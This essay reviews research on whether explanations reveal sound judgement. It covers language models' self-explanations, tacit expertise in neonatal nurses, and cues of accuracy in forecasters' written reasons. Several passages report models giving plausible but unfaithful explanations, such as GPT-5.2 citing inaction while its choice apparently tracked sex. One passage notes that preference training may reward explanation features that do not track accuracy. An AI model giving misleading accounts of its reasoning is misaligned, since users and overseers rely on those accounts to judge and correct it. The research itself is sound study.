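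To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped the predictors as much, the researchers also gave them explanations written by a different model that had reached the same answer. This applies Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders to machines. The models' own explanations produced a larger gain in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 per cent with a model's own explanations and 31.7 per cent with an outsider's. An outsider that had only the case and the answer therefore provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The rest is evidence that models have some knowledge of their own reasoning, though not much.

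In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, a model's explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Very small models had the worst rates, while leading models had a rate of around 7 per cent. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide what a self-driving car should do if going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to go straight and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. Under that principle, it should still have gone straight when the researchers swapped the men and the women, but it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

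That explanation would satisfy most readers, because the principle is respectable and fits the decision. Only the altered case shows that something else affected the decision, apparently the sex of the people in the road. Across all the models, explanations helped least on these moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for predicting diabetes. When models estimated people's incomes, changes in education or occupation were more likely to expose a misleading explanation than changes in race or sex, so the failures did not come mainly from hiding bias. Mayne and colleagues think models mostly struggle to describe how they use complicated information.

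A model that answers inconsistently would also look unfaithful on this test, since no explanation could make it predictable. The researchers checked this for two models by having them answer each question many times. For one, Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor would have reached a gain of about 78 per cent, while the gain from the explanations was 36 per cent. Inconsistency therefore accounted for less than half of the shortfall. The test covers only yes-or-no decisions about short descriptions, in settings where the models had no obvious reason to mislead, and an average gain does not guarantee that any one explanation is faithful.

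### Whether a useful explanation is the true one

An explanation can help people predict a model's answers without giving the real cause of those answers. Suppose a model predicts that an employee will leave and gives low pay as the reason, but the prediction actually depends on the employee's junior job title. Most low-paid employees have junior titles, so the explanation will usually predict the model's answers. It fails only for the few well-paid junior employees and for senior employees who are badly paid.

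Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes this point about a different use of language models. Researchers increasingly ask models to predict what people will choose and to say why. Wang distinguishes predicting a decision from giving a plausible rationale for it, and both from explaining what caused it. A system could predict choices from statistical patterns and attach a psychologically convincing story to each one without having found the cause of any of them. The paper is an argument about standards of evidence and reports no new experiments.

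Wang is concerned with models' accounts of human decisions, and Mayne and colleagues with models' accounts of their own decisions, so the papers don't contradict each other. A model may describe its own reasoning fairly well and still be wrong about why a customer cancelled an order. But Wang's standard can be applied to both kinds of account. It requires researchers to specify what an explanation is supposed to identify and show that it does better than a story made up by someone who knows only the outcome. The comparison with outside models partly meets this standard, and the small margin is a reason to be modest about what the models' explanations reveal.

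A manager might ask an AI system to read a committee's papers and explain why the committee rejected a proposal. The answer may be plausible and well written, but it is an outsider's guess, and the committee members may not know the reason themselves.

### What faithfulness adds to an assessment of judgement

Faithfulness matters when the listener can't check every step of an argument or wants to know whether to trust the judge next time, because the listener is then using the reasons as evidence of the judge's method. It hardly matters for a single answer that the listener can check in full, such as the bat-and-ball sum. Suppose, for illustration, that when explanations are faithful, 90 per cent of sound judges and 20 per cent of unsound ones give reasons that stand up to scrutiny. When judges instead invent explanations by picking whatever sounds best, 80 per cent of both groups give reasons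 that stand up.

If a client knows that the explanation is faithful, good reasons multiply the odds that the judge is sound by 4.5, raising the chance from 50 to 82 per cent. If half of all explanations are invented and the client can't tell which, 85 per cent of sound judges and 50 per cent of unsound ones will give good reasons. Good reasons then multiply the odds by only 1.7, raising the chance to 63 per cent. If the client knows that the explanation is invented, the chance stays at 50 per cent.

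A faithful explanation can be just as valuable when the reasons are bad. A lender who learns that a model rejects applicants for having moved house recently can drop the model before any loans go wrong. If the explanation had given a false but better-sounding reason, the lender might not have found the problem until borrowers defaulted years later. A faithful explanation also helps applicants correct errors. Someone turned down for a missed payment can show that the bank made a mistake, but correcting the record won't help if the payment never affected the decision.

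The practical check is to change the detail that the explanation relies on and see whether the decision changes, then change a detail that the explanation calls irrelevant and see whether it stays the same. With a model, this takes a few minutes, though each version needs several runs because answers vary. With a person, the altered case has to arrive later, mixed in with others, or they will simply try to be consistent. (Changed problems can also test whether the answers are correct, which is a separate use of them.)

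A judge who fails this check may still have excellent judgement, like the fire officer who credited a sixth sense. The client should then give the explanations no weight and rely on the judge's record. Without a record, the client has very little to go on.

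## Experts who cannot explain and speakers who cannot do

An expert who can't explain a decision may still have had good reasons for it, and an interviewer can sometimes find out what they were. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter did this in *Critical decision method* (1993) by interviewing 17 nurses, who had worked in neonatal intensive care for about eight years on average. A main danger on these wards is sepsis, an infection of the blood that can kill a premature baby within a day or so. The laboratory needs time to grow bacteria from a blood sample, so a baby's life may depend on a nurse persuading a doctor to start antibiotics before the result arrives.

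### How interviewers found the nurses' cues

The researchers first asked the nurses to describe cases in which their judgement had made a difference to a baby. When the nurses explained how they had known something was wrong, they mostly credited experience or intuition. They may have answered this way partly because the interviewers did not say at this stage what kind of detail they wanted, a point Feldon (2007) makes in *Erratum*, which corrects an earlier description of the study.

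The researchers then went through specific incidents step by step, asking the nurses what they had seen at each point, what it had suggested to them and what they had expected to happen next. Nurses who couldn't say how to recognise sepsis could often remember how a particular baby had looked on a particular night.

Klein describes such a case in *The Power of Intuition* (2003). A trainee noticed that a baby was rather sleepy, that a pinprick on her heel was still bleeding a little and that her temperature had drifted down. Each sign could have been harmless. The trainee did not put them together and just turned up the heat in the incubator. An experienced colleague walking past thought the baby looked wrong, and saw that her skin was also slightly mottled and her belly slightly rounded. The colleague got a doctor to start antibiotics at once, and tests later confirmed sepsis.

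The nurses in the study used about 70 cues, and 25 of those cues did not appear in the medical and nursing literature of the time. Kahneman and Klein add that a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Anyone who checked a nurse's explanation against a textbook would therefore have marked some of the correct parts as mistakes. The nurses were just as good at their jobs before the interviews, but their explanations went from almost nothing to the material for a training programme.

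Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings before researchers created that programme. According to a grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research funding, the team also planned to ask experienced and novice nurses whether its account of nurses' decisions was valid and useful. But researchers can't calculate a likelihood ratio for each cue from nurses' agreement. They would have to count how often babies without sepsis show the same cue. The nurses had also picked cases in which they believed they had helped. The study is therefore good evidence that nurses notice more than they can readily say, but weaker evidence of how well any one cue predicts infection.

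Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used the same method to study necrotizing enterocolitis, a disease in which part of a baby's bowel dies. Militello asked 19 nurses to describe a case where they had correctly suspected the disease, then one where they had suspected it wrongly and one where they had missed the early signs. The analysts divided the stories at the 117 points where a nurse's view of the baby had changed, and recorded the cues and the level of concern at each.

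Nursing textbooks mostly listed the signs of the disease without separating early ones from late ones. The nurses had a rough sequence:

- One or two early signs in the gut, such as a swelling belly, made them watch more closely.
- Two or more of these, together with signs of infection such as a change of colour, usually made them call a doctor or the nurse in charge.
- Any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured belly, meant that the baby needed a doctor immediately.

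Militello was surprised to find few differences between the 14 nurses whom managers had nominated as experts and the five who had spent only one to three years in neonatal intensive care. Five nurses are too few for a firm conclusion, but Militello suggests that two years may be enough to learn these strategies, so knowledge that is hard to put into words isn't necessarily rare or slow to acquire.

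### Tacit knowledge and cognitive task analysis

The term tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." His first example was that people can recognise a familiar face among thousands but usually can't say how. He also noted that police can help a witness describe a face by offering pictures of noses, mouths and other features to choose from. The witness then communicates something they couldn't have said unaided, though they still can't say how they match the pictures to their memory.

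In an earlier book, Polanyi used the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side. For the same tilt, the curve should be a quarter as sharp at twice the speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and a physicist who can derive it may still be unable to ride.

Cognitive task analysis uses interviews and related methods to try to recover what experts notice and how they use it. Kahneman and Klein explain that researchers use the interview to infer how an expert made a decision, rather than simply accepting the expert's account of it. The questions serve much the same purpose as the police pictures. But some of what the nurses knew, such as exactly which shade of skin is worrying, is probably easier to show a trainee than to describe.

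Experts often have to teach, so gaps in their explanations matter. In *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, Feldon and Stowe say that experts' unaided explanations contain significant inaccuracies and omissions, and that teaching based on cognitive task analysis is consistently more effective. In *Cognitive task analysis for expert-based instruction in healthcare*, Clark puts the average gain in learning at 45 per cent over existing methods of analysing a task. But Feldon and Stowe warn that earlier studies had not separated the effect of better content from the effect of lesson design, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from including what the experts had left out.

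Experts may also reach the same decision in different ways. *Cognitive Tools for Assessment and Learning in a High Information Flow Environment* (Lajoie, Azevedo and Fleiszer, 1998) found that expert nurses in surgical intensive care agreed on what to do but varied greatly in how they decided. A client who hears two experts give different reasons for the same decision shouldn't assume that one of them is confused.

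### Inferring what experts know from what they do

Goldberg modelled clinical psychologists' judgements using only their ratings, and a language model can attempt something similar in words. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this with maths tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used real conversations that end with a child's mistake. In one, a tutor asks for the value of 6 times 9 + 2 and the child answers 99. For each mistake, the researchers had a novice tutor's original reply and a reply from an expert who had seen the same conversation.

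Earlier researchers had used cognitive task analysis with four expert tutors to produce a three-step guide, in which the tutor infers the type of error, chooses a strategy and identifies the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to the older model GPT-4o and asked it to write down the steps in the experts' thinking. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote one guide without seeing any conversations and another from the conversations but limited to three steps.

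In the first experiment, GPT-4o used each guide to reply to 122 new mistakes. It then scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and how human they sounded. In the second, people with no experience of tutoring maths studied one of the guides, or none, and replied to five mistakes each. The final analysis included between 85 and 99 people from each group. GPT-4o scored their replies only for usefulness and caring, and the researchers compared them with the experts' replies to the same mistakes.

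| Guide | GPT-4o's replies: points gained over no guide | Novices' replies: points behind the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps, from conversations | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| GPT-4o's three steps, from conversations | 0.62 | 0.46 |

The guide that GPT-4o wrote freely from the conversations beat the experts' own guide by 0.246 points in the first experiment and 0.517 in the second. Novices who used GPT-4o's guide scored about as well as the experts. Cho and colleagues conclude that experts know things they struggle to put into words, and that a language model can recover some of this knowledge from their behaviour.

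The results support the second half of that conclusion better than the first. GPT-4o's guide scored 0.284 points higher when the model had seen the conversations, so they contained something useful that it would not have written otherwise. But this doesn't show that the experts couldn't have said it. Most of the advantage over the experts' guide came from warmth, and the differences in usefulness were not statistically significant in either experiment. The second of the eight steps in GPT-4o's guide was to begin by acknowledging the student's effort, and about 60 per cent of the novices' replies opened with something like "Good try". An expert tutor could surely have given that advice if an interviewer had asked for it.

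The form of the guides may also have mattered. The experts' guide lists around ten options at two of its three steps, and encouragement is just one of them, while GPT-4o's longer guide gives direct instructions. When GPT-4o had to keep to three steps, its guide was no longer significantly better than the experts'. Two college websites' general tips on correcting students scored about as well overall as GPT-4o's best guide, but that guide scored 0.4 and 0.6 points higher on usefulness. The usefulness scores are better evidence than the overall scores that GPT-4o had found something specific to maths.

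GPT-4o wrote the guides, used them and marked the results. The findings mostly held when the researchers had a different model do the marking, and when they repeated the first experiment with two newer Claude models. With a weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, the experts' guide scored highest. The researchers also had eight experienced tutors rate some of the replies. The tutors' ranking correlated with GPT-4o's at .71 overall but only .54 for usefulness, the quality that matters most to a child who is stuck. The researchers did not test whether any child learned more. GPT-4o, using its best guide, outscored the expert tutors by 0.675 points, perhaps because it tutors better or because it gives higher marks to replies like its own.

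Language models may also have knowledge that they can't report. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that they can have tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, which differs from Polanyi's. For Davies, a system tacitly knows a rule if nobody wrote the rule into it but the rule corresponds to an internal structure that causes its behaviour. As an example, Budding cites an experiment in which researchers altered a model's internal association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris. The model then answered as if the tower were in Berlin, even mentioning the Brandenburg Gate when asked about walking there. If a model's decisions depend on structures like this, it can make a good decision and still explain it badly, as a nurse can.

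### People who can talk like practitioners

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have studied the opposite case, people who speak a profession's language fluently but can't do its work. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), they distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to practise a skill, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss it as practitioners do. People acquire interactional expertise by talking with practitioners for a long time. Collins acquired his over decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, though he did none of their experiments or calculations.

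Collins and his colleagues test for it with an imitation game, adapted from the one Alan Turing proposed for machines. A judge from some group sends written questions to two hidden people, one from the same group and one pretending to be, and tries to tell which is which. In a version reported in *Nature* in 2006, Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered seven questions, and nine researchers in the field compared the answers. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

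The researchers also played the game with colour-blind people, who have spent their lives hearing others talk about colour. Judges usually failed to spot colour-blind people pretending to see colours normally. They were much better at spotting people with normal vision who pretended to be colour-blind, and people without perfect pitch who claimed to have it. Neither group had grown up hearing the relevant kind of talk. The colour-blind players could discuss red and green convincingly, but they could not be relied on to sort wires by colour.

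Interactional expertise involves real understanding. Collins understood the physics well enough to follow disputes and ask sensible questions, and Collins and Evans think that people who manage or review specialists' work often rely on the same ability. Someone like Collins might be good at judging which of two research groups to believe but hopeless at judging how to adjust a detector. This is another form of fractionated expertise. The imitation game tests only talk, so it can't show where such expertise begins and ends. If the pretender and the practitioner give equally convincing answers, those answers have a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence that someone can do the work.

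Language models seem to be speakers who cannot do, since they learn to discuss surgery from text without ever operating. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen report that judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona. But these were ordinary conversations, and the judges were not looking for signs of professional skill.

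The comparison between models and interactional experts is imperfect in two ways. First, Collins and Evans think that reading is not enough for interactional expertise. They put people who know a science only from its journals in a lower category, because such readers don't know which papers the specialists ignore. A model's training text also includes informal discussions, so the model may pick up some of this knowledge, but not what specialists say only to one another. Second, models practise some skills, such as programming. The comparison fits best in areas such as business strategy, where models have trained on a lot of text but had little practice.

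### Whether asking for reasons changes the decision

Being asked to explain a decision sometimes changes what an adviser decides, so a client who responds to all this by making every adviser explain every decision may get different decisions.

In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked for a consumer magazine. Half of the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about something unrelated. All then rated the jams. On average, the ratings of students who had not analysed their reasons correlated at .55 with the trained tasters' ranking, compared with .11 for students who had.

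Wilson and Schooler think that people who look for reasons find the ones that are easiest to put into words, such as how lumpy a jam is, and then change their opinion to match. The students may have believed the reasons they gave, and those reasons may even have caused their ratings. An explanation can therefore be faithful because the search for reasons changed the judgement to fit it.

Students who disagree with professional tasters about jam may not be wrong. A later experiment by Wilson and colleagues (1993) instead measured how satisfied students were with their own choices. Students chose a poster to take home, some after writing down their reasons, and those who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters a few weeks later. Both experiments were small and concerned matters of taste, so they are weak evidence about how a surgeon would decide.

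Describing a face can also make it harder to recognise, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. In an experiment by Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), people watched a video of a bank robbery. Some then described the robber's face, and others listed American states and their capitals. Those who had described the face were 25 percentage points less likely to pick the robber out of a line-up.

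In 2014, dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment, following a plan agreed in advance. When people described the robber immediately after the video, they were only 4 percentage points less likely to identify him. When they waited 20 minutes and described him shortly before the line-up, the difference was 16 points. The effect is real but depends heavily on timing. The robber was always in the line-up, so we can't tell from the results whether describing him had damaged people's memories or only made them more reluctant to pick anyone.

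Giving reasons often helps on other kinds of task. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) pooled 94 studies and found that people who just said their thoughts aloud performed about as well as people who worked in silence, while people who had to explain what they were doing usually performed better. Many of the tasks were puzzles and problems that people can work through in steps. Asking for explanations also improved accuracy in an experiment with economics exam questions. Explaining seems most likely to do harm where a skill depends on something hard to describe, such as a taste, a face or perhaps the look of a sick baby. Making an experienced nurse justify each suspicion in writing may therefore improve the records but make the suspicions less accurate, although nobody has shown this for nurses.

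Asking a language model to explain its decisions can also change them. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices between pairs of gambles. They asked for the choice alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. They measured how closely each model's choices matched those of an agent that always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff. Such an agent values a 70 per cent chance of $100 at $70.

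One-sentence explanations moved most models closer to that agent, but longer mathematical explanations often moved them part of the way back. Ge and colleagues suggest that models without training in mathematical reasoning may write more when asked for mathematics without reasoning better. Both kinds of explanation moved Claude Haiku 4.5 further from the agent. More than half of the models trained to reason, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, chose much the same way whatever explanation the researchers asked for.

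The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, which the researchers varied in order, wording and presentation. The option with the highest average payoff is also not always the wisest choice, since someone who can't afford to lose may sensibly take a smaller but certain amount. So the results are stronger evidence that the request can change a model's choice than that it improves or worsens that choice.

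Ge and colleagues did not separate explanations written before the choice from those written after it. The order matters for a language model because only reasons written before the choice can change it. A request made in advance for reasons may still affect the choice, even if the model writes them afterwards. A user can check for this effect by asking the same question several times with and without the request. If the answers differ, the model is explaining a decision it might not have made without the request.

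## Reading an explanation for signs of accuracy

Sometimes a client can't check an adviser's training or test the adviser on altered cases, and has only the written explanation to judge by. Forecasting tournaments are a good place to test whether explanations contain signs of good judgement, because many forecasters explain their probabilities, which can later be compared with what happened.

Tournaments usually score forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

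Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A forecaster who gives an 80 per cent chance to an event that then happens scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If the event doesn't happen, the score is 0.64. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

### Sixty patterns in 55,463 explanations

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses explanations from the IARPA forecasting tournament that produced the superforecasters. The dataset includes each forecaster's first explanation for each yes-or-no question, excluding any shorter than ten words. This left 55,463 explanations, with a median length of 35 words.

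The researchers described sixty patterns of reasoning and predicted whether each would accompany better forecasts, worse ones or neither. For example, "statistical reasoning" means using past events or data to inform the forecast, and "simplification bias" means treating a complicated situation as a simple one. GPT-4o read each question, forecast and explanation, and scored every pattern 0 (no evidence), 1 (some evidence) or 2 (clear evidence). Scoring the whole collection cost about $400.

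A statistical procedure then combined the pattern scores into one composite score, using the weights that best predicted accuracy and giving no weight to patterns that added little. The researchers fitted the weights on four-fifths of the data and tested them on the other fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every fifth.

The measure of a single forecast's accuracy compared its Brier score with that of the median of the previous 11 people's forecasts on the same question. The measure of a forecaster's accuracy averaged how well the person did relative to others over a season, and covered only people who had explained at least ten forecasts. The composite correlated with accuracy at .19 for single forecasts and .51 for forecasters. The correlations for older methods, which mostly count different kinds of words, were .06 and .39.

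A correlation of .19 accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in accuracy, while .51 accounts for about 26 per cent. Much of the difference is due to luck. Someone who correctly judges that an event has a 10 per cent chance will score an excellent 0.01 nine times out of ten and a terrible 0.81 the other time, and the explanation can't show which it will be. Over dozens of questions, the luck largely cancels out. The two measures also differ slightly, because a forecaster's season score depends on updating as news arrives, while the measure for single forecasts uses only the first forecast.

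A track record is still better evidence about a forecaster. When one season was used to predict the next, later accuracy correlated at .70 with past accuracy and at .55 with the composite. (For single forecasts, the composite's correlation was slightly higher, at .16 compared with .13.) But a newcomer has no record, and even one explanation can help. In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) had programs pick out promising forecasters from each person's first written explanation. Of the 100 people each program ranked highest, between 64 and 67 were in the better half. Ranking people by the score of their first forecast did no better, with 62, and required waiting for the outcome.

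### Which patterns went with accuracy

The pattern with the largest positive weight was a match between the explanation and the probability given. A forecaster who describes a close contest and then gives one side a 95 per cent chance fails this test. Attention to the time left was also a useful sign, especially for identifying good forecasters. In one example, with less than two weeks left in 2013, a forecaster gave a 2 per cent chance that talks with North Korea would resume before the end of the year, and pointed out that time was running out.

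Extreme confidence had the largest negative weight for single forecasts, followed by looking only for evidence that supports a favoured outcome. For forecasters, the worst signs were oversimplifying, giving a number that didn't match the explanation, and looking at the details of the present case but not at how similar cases had turned out.

*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, by Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, quotes two people who were asked in 2019 whether North Korea would soon test a medium-range or longer missile. One wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. The other noted that the last such launch had been in 2017. The first explanation is more vivid, but a forecaster can use the second to estimate a rough probability. Across four seasons of the IARPA tournament, forecasters' use of comparisons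 with past events correlated with their accuracy at .32. Weighing conflicting considerations, with words like "however", correlated at .28.

In the final season, forecasters could tick a box to say they had considered similar past cases. Ticking the box correlated with accuracy at only .15, compared with .33 for comparisons that a program found in the text. A client should therefore look for the comparison itself rather than rely on an adviser's claim to have made one.

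GPT-4o found causal reasoning in 77 per cent of explanations of forecasts and statistical reasoning in only 19 per cent. Causal reasoning had a slightly negative weight in the composite once the other patterns were taken into account. Nearly everyone can give the kind of plausible account of why something will happen that most readers expect from an expert.

Confident and cautious wording are both hard to interpret. Karvetski and colleagues found that extreme confidence was a sign of a less accurate forecast, but describing an outcome as inevitable or impossible was a sign of a more accurate one. They had made no prediction about such descriptions, because they can be justified. Zong and colleagues found that the best forecasters on a public website made more uncertain statements than the worst. But when they compared financial analysts' most and least accurate forecasts of company earnings,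 allowing for differences between analysts, the most accurate ones contained fewer uncertain statements. A good forecaster may hedge more than others in general but less when the evidence is strong. A reader who sees only one forecast can't tell whether its hedging reflects the forecaster's general habit or weak evidence.

Some habits that careful readers might look for may be excellent, but they were too rare to test. The researchers dropped ten patterns that appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of explanations, including assessing the reliability of a source, breaking a problem into parts and stating how confident the writer was in each step.

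The composite score identified poor forecasts much better than excellent ones. The researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score. From the lowest group to the highest within each third, average accuracy improved by 0.09 Brier points in the bottom third, 0.01 in the middle third and 0.02 in the top third. Choosing the forecasts with the best explanations therefore did little to improve a combined forecast, but choosing the people with the best average composite scores did help. As in the worked example of the adviser, a poor explanation can be stronger evidence than a good one.

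GPT-4o might have recognised good forecasts because it already knew what had happened between 2011 and 2015. To test this, the researchers applied the same weights to another study, with different forecasters and questions that resolved in the summer of 2025, after the model's training data ended. The correlations fell only slightly, to .16 for single forecasts and .46 for forecasters, so memory can't explain most of the result. Both studies were about forecasting, though, and the same weights may not work for medical advice or legal opinions.

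### What human readers reward

In the tournament's last season, forecasters rated the usefulness of some explanations on a five-point scale. In the 2025 study, participants rated how much each explanation helped them revise their own forecasts. The table shows how strongly the average ratings and the composite correlated with accuracy.

| | Tournament: composite | Tournament: human ratings | 2025 study: composite | 2025 study: human ratings |
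|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts | .23 | .07 | .16 | .19 |
| Forecasters | .50 | .40 | .46 | .33 |

The gap between .07 and .23 makes human readers look worse than they probably are. The tournament's raters judged how well an explanation followed a training checklist, whereas the researchers fitted the composite to predict accuracy. GPT-4o also saw the forecast, but the raters saw only the explanation, so the raters couldn't use the pattern with the largest positive weight. In the 2025 study, the human ratings predicted accuracy slightly better than the composite did for single forecasts. The composite was clearly better for forecasters in that study, but its lead of .50 to .40 in the tournament could have been due to chance, because only 141 forecasters had enough rated explanations.

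Longer explanations tended to get higher ratings in both studies. In the tournament, ratings correlated at .62 with length (measured as the square root of the word count), but length had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the forecast (−.03). In the 2025 study, ratings correlated with length at .53, more strongly than with any of the sixty patterns.

The tournament's raters tended to favour the right features, such as concrete facts, and to dislike vague generalities, but they gave these features the wrong weights. When the researchers considered all the features together, extreme confidence was the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast, yet it barely affected the ratings.

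Forecasters who wrote longer explanations were somewhat more accurate over a season, with a correlation of .24 in the main tournament data. Commitment may explain this, since people who care about the contest probably research more and write more. But when the same person writes three paragraphs for one forecast and three lines for another, the longer explanation is no reason to prefer the first forecast.

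### Choosing between two explanations

People may find it easier to compare two explanations than to score each one. Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, using 279 explanations written by teams of 5 to 21 people. The teams had answered 17 problems with known solutions, ranging from logic questions to working out where someone had taken a photograph. Raters saw two teams' explanations for the same problem and chose the better justified one. The raters were 218 novices recruited online and six experts, who were researchers with training in logic or the psychology of reasoning. The experts compared explanations for nine of the problems.

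When one team's answer was more accurate than the other's, novices chose that team's explanation 62 per cent of the time and experts 74 per cent. Guessing would have given 50 per cent. *Measuring Quality of General Reasoning* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, reported higher figures of 68 and 78 per cent because it counted the majority's choice for each pair. A single reader should expect to do about as well as the lower figures. Novices took a median of only 9 seconds to choose and experts 14, although most raters had already seen the explanations in other pairs.

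The experts did badly on one probability problem. Groups A and B have 100 members each. In Group A, 20 per cent have a flying licence, and in Group B, 60 per cent do. If a person picked at random from the two groups has no licence, how likely is it that this person belongs to Group A? Group A has 80 people without a licence and Group B has 40, so the answer is 80 out of 120, or 67 per cent.

One team gave this answer in a few lines. Another wrote out Bayes' theorem in symbols, worked through it and got 25 per cent, which would be correct for someone who did have a licence. The second explanation looks more expert, and a reader has to go back to the question to find the error.

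Only 7 per cent of the answers to this problem were correct. Experts chose the explanation for the more accurate answer 44 per cent of the time (45 per cent in the 2022 version), and novices 52 per cent. Marcoci and colleagues suggest that the experts struggled because so few answers were correct that they were mostly comparing wrong ones. That can't be the whole reason, because only 17 per cent of teams identified the source of a mystery document, yet novices chose the more accurate team's explanation 74 per cent of the time. A reader can probably confirm a document's source at a glance once someone has found it, but has to do the calculation to check a probability.

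Readers can also be consistently wrong. On one question about criticising an argument, 86 per cent of the teams' answers were correct, but novices chose the explanation for the correct answer only 36 per cent of the time.

Longer explanations tended to support better answers in this study. On the nine problems that both groups rated, word count correlated with accuracy at .27, novices' choices at .34 and experts' choices at .41. A team could solve these problems by working through them, so longer explanations may have contained more of the working. Writing a longer explanation for a forecast about next year's politics is less likely to bring the writer closer to the answer.

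### How far raters agree

Two people who read the same explanation often disagree about how good it is. In the tournament, two raters' scores for the same explanations correlated at only .33 on average. When choosing between two explanations, novices agreed 71 per cent of the time and experts 81 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Detailed standards don't solve the problem. After the failures over the 11 September attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons, the US intelligence community adopted written standards that require analysts' reports to, for example, describe the quality of sources and consider alternatives. In one experiment, 15 people with experience of marking essays practised for two hours with a scoring guide based on these standards. Each then scored 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and anything below .40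 is poor, the reliability of a single rater was .37. Averaging the scores of three raters raised the reliability to .61, and averaging all 15 raised it to .90.

An organisation that scores explanations should therefore use several raters. But averaging their scores removes the differences between raters and leaves the preferences they share. If all fifteen like long reports, their average will reliably favour long reports. The experiment measured agreement and did not test whether the highest-scoring reports had reached better conclusions.

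When a language model rates explanations, its ratings can depend on how many patterns it assesses at once. GPT-4o gave fairly stable scores when it assessed all sixty patterns together. But when Karvetski and colleagues had it assess one pattern at a time, it rated the explanation as clearly failing to match the forecast in 497 of 500 cases. A model asked to check for one particular fault may therefore find it in almost any explanation.

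### What to look for

The table turns these findings into advice for someone reading a forecast.

| Feature of the explanation | How to treat it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The number fits the reasons | Credit | It had the largest positive weight for both forecasts and forecasters |
| A rate or precedent from similar past cases | Credit, after checking that the cases are similar | Better forecasters used more of them |
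| Attention to the deadline and the exact question | Credit | Many events are possible but unlikely to happen in time |
| Specific facts | Credit a little, if they are true | They went with accuracy, but readers gave them too much weight |
| Serious points on the other side | Credit a little | They marked better forecasters in earlier work, but added nothing to the newer composite |
| Near-certainty without strong evidence | Count against | It was the worst sign for a single forecast, and readers tended to overlook it |
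| Only favourable evidence, or one simple cause | Count against | Both went with lower accuracy |
| Gut feeling or vague generalities | Count against | Both went with lower accuracy |
| Length | Ignore for a single forecast | It had almost no relation to accuracy |
| Words such as "perhaps" and "might" | Ignore | The evidence points both ways |
| A plausible causal story | Ignore unless it can be checked | Most explanations have one |

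For a single forecast, the table is useful mainly for screening out weak explanations. A client who wants to choose between two forecasters should read at least ten explanations from each, because the correlation of .51 comes from averages over ten or more explanations.

The advice about gut feeling is for forecasts of world politics, and it would be harmful if applied to experts like the neonatal nurses.

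### When the writer can produce the features on request

These correlations come from people who mostly had no reason to write explanations that would score well. When people do have a reason, their explanations can show more of these features without their forecasts improving much. In the tournament's final season, the organisers told some forecasters that they would be judged by how well their explanations followed the training guidelines. Karvetski and colleagues found that these forecasters wrote about 21 more words per explanation and made more comparisons with past cases, but their accuracy was only 0.04 standard deviations higher, less than half the gain associated with training.

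Training can also make explanations look better without a measurable gain in accuracy. The tournament's organisers randomly assigned forecasters to receive training in probability or none, and Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 new forecasters who received it with 199 who didn't. The trained group used more statistical reasoning and more facts, but the two groups' accuracy was nearly identical. Other analyses of the tournament found that such training does improve accuracy, so this smaller comparison may have missed a real benefit.

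A language model can make the same change in seconds. Suppose a model gives an event a 30 per cent chance, and the user asks it to rewrite the explanation with a precedent, a counterargument and a remark about the deadline. The new version would probably get a higher composite score. If the forecast is still 30 per cent, the rewrite won't change its Brier score, whatever the outcome. The added features are then evidence of what the user asked for. A developer who trains a model on raters' preferences may unintentionally teach it to add such features, since raters prefer longer explanations and a factual style.

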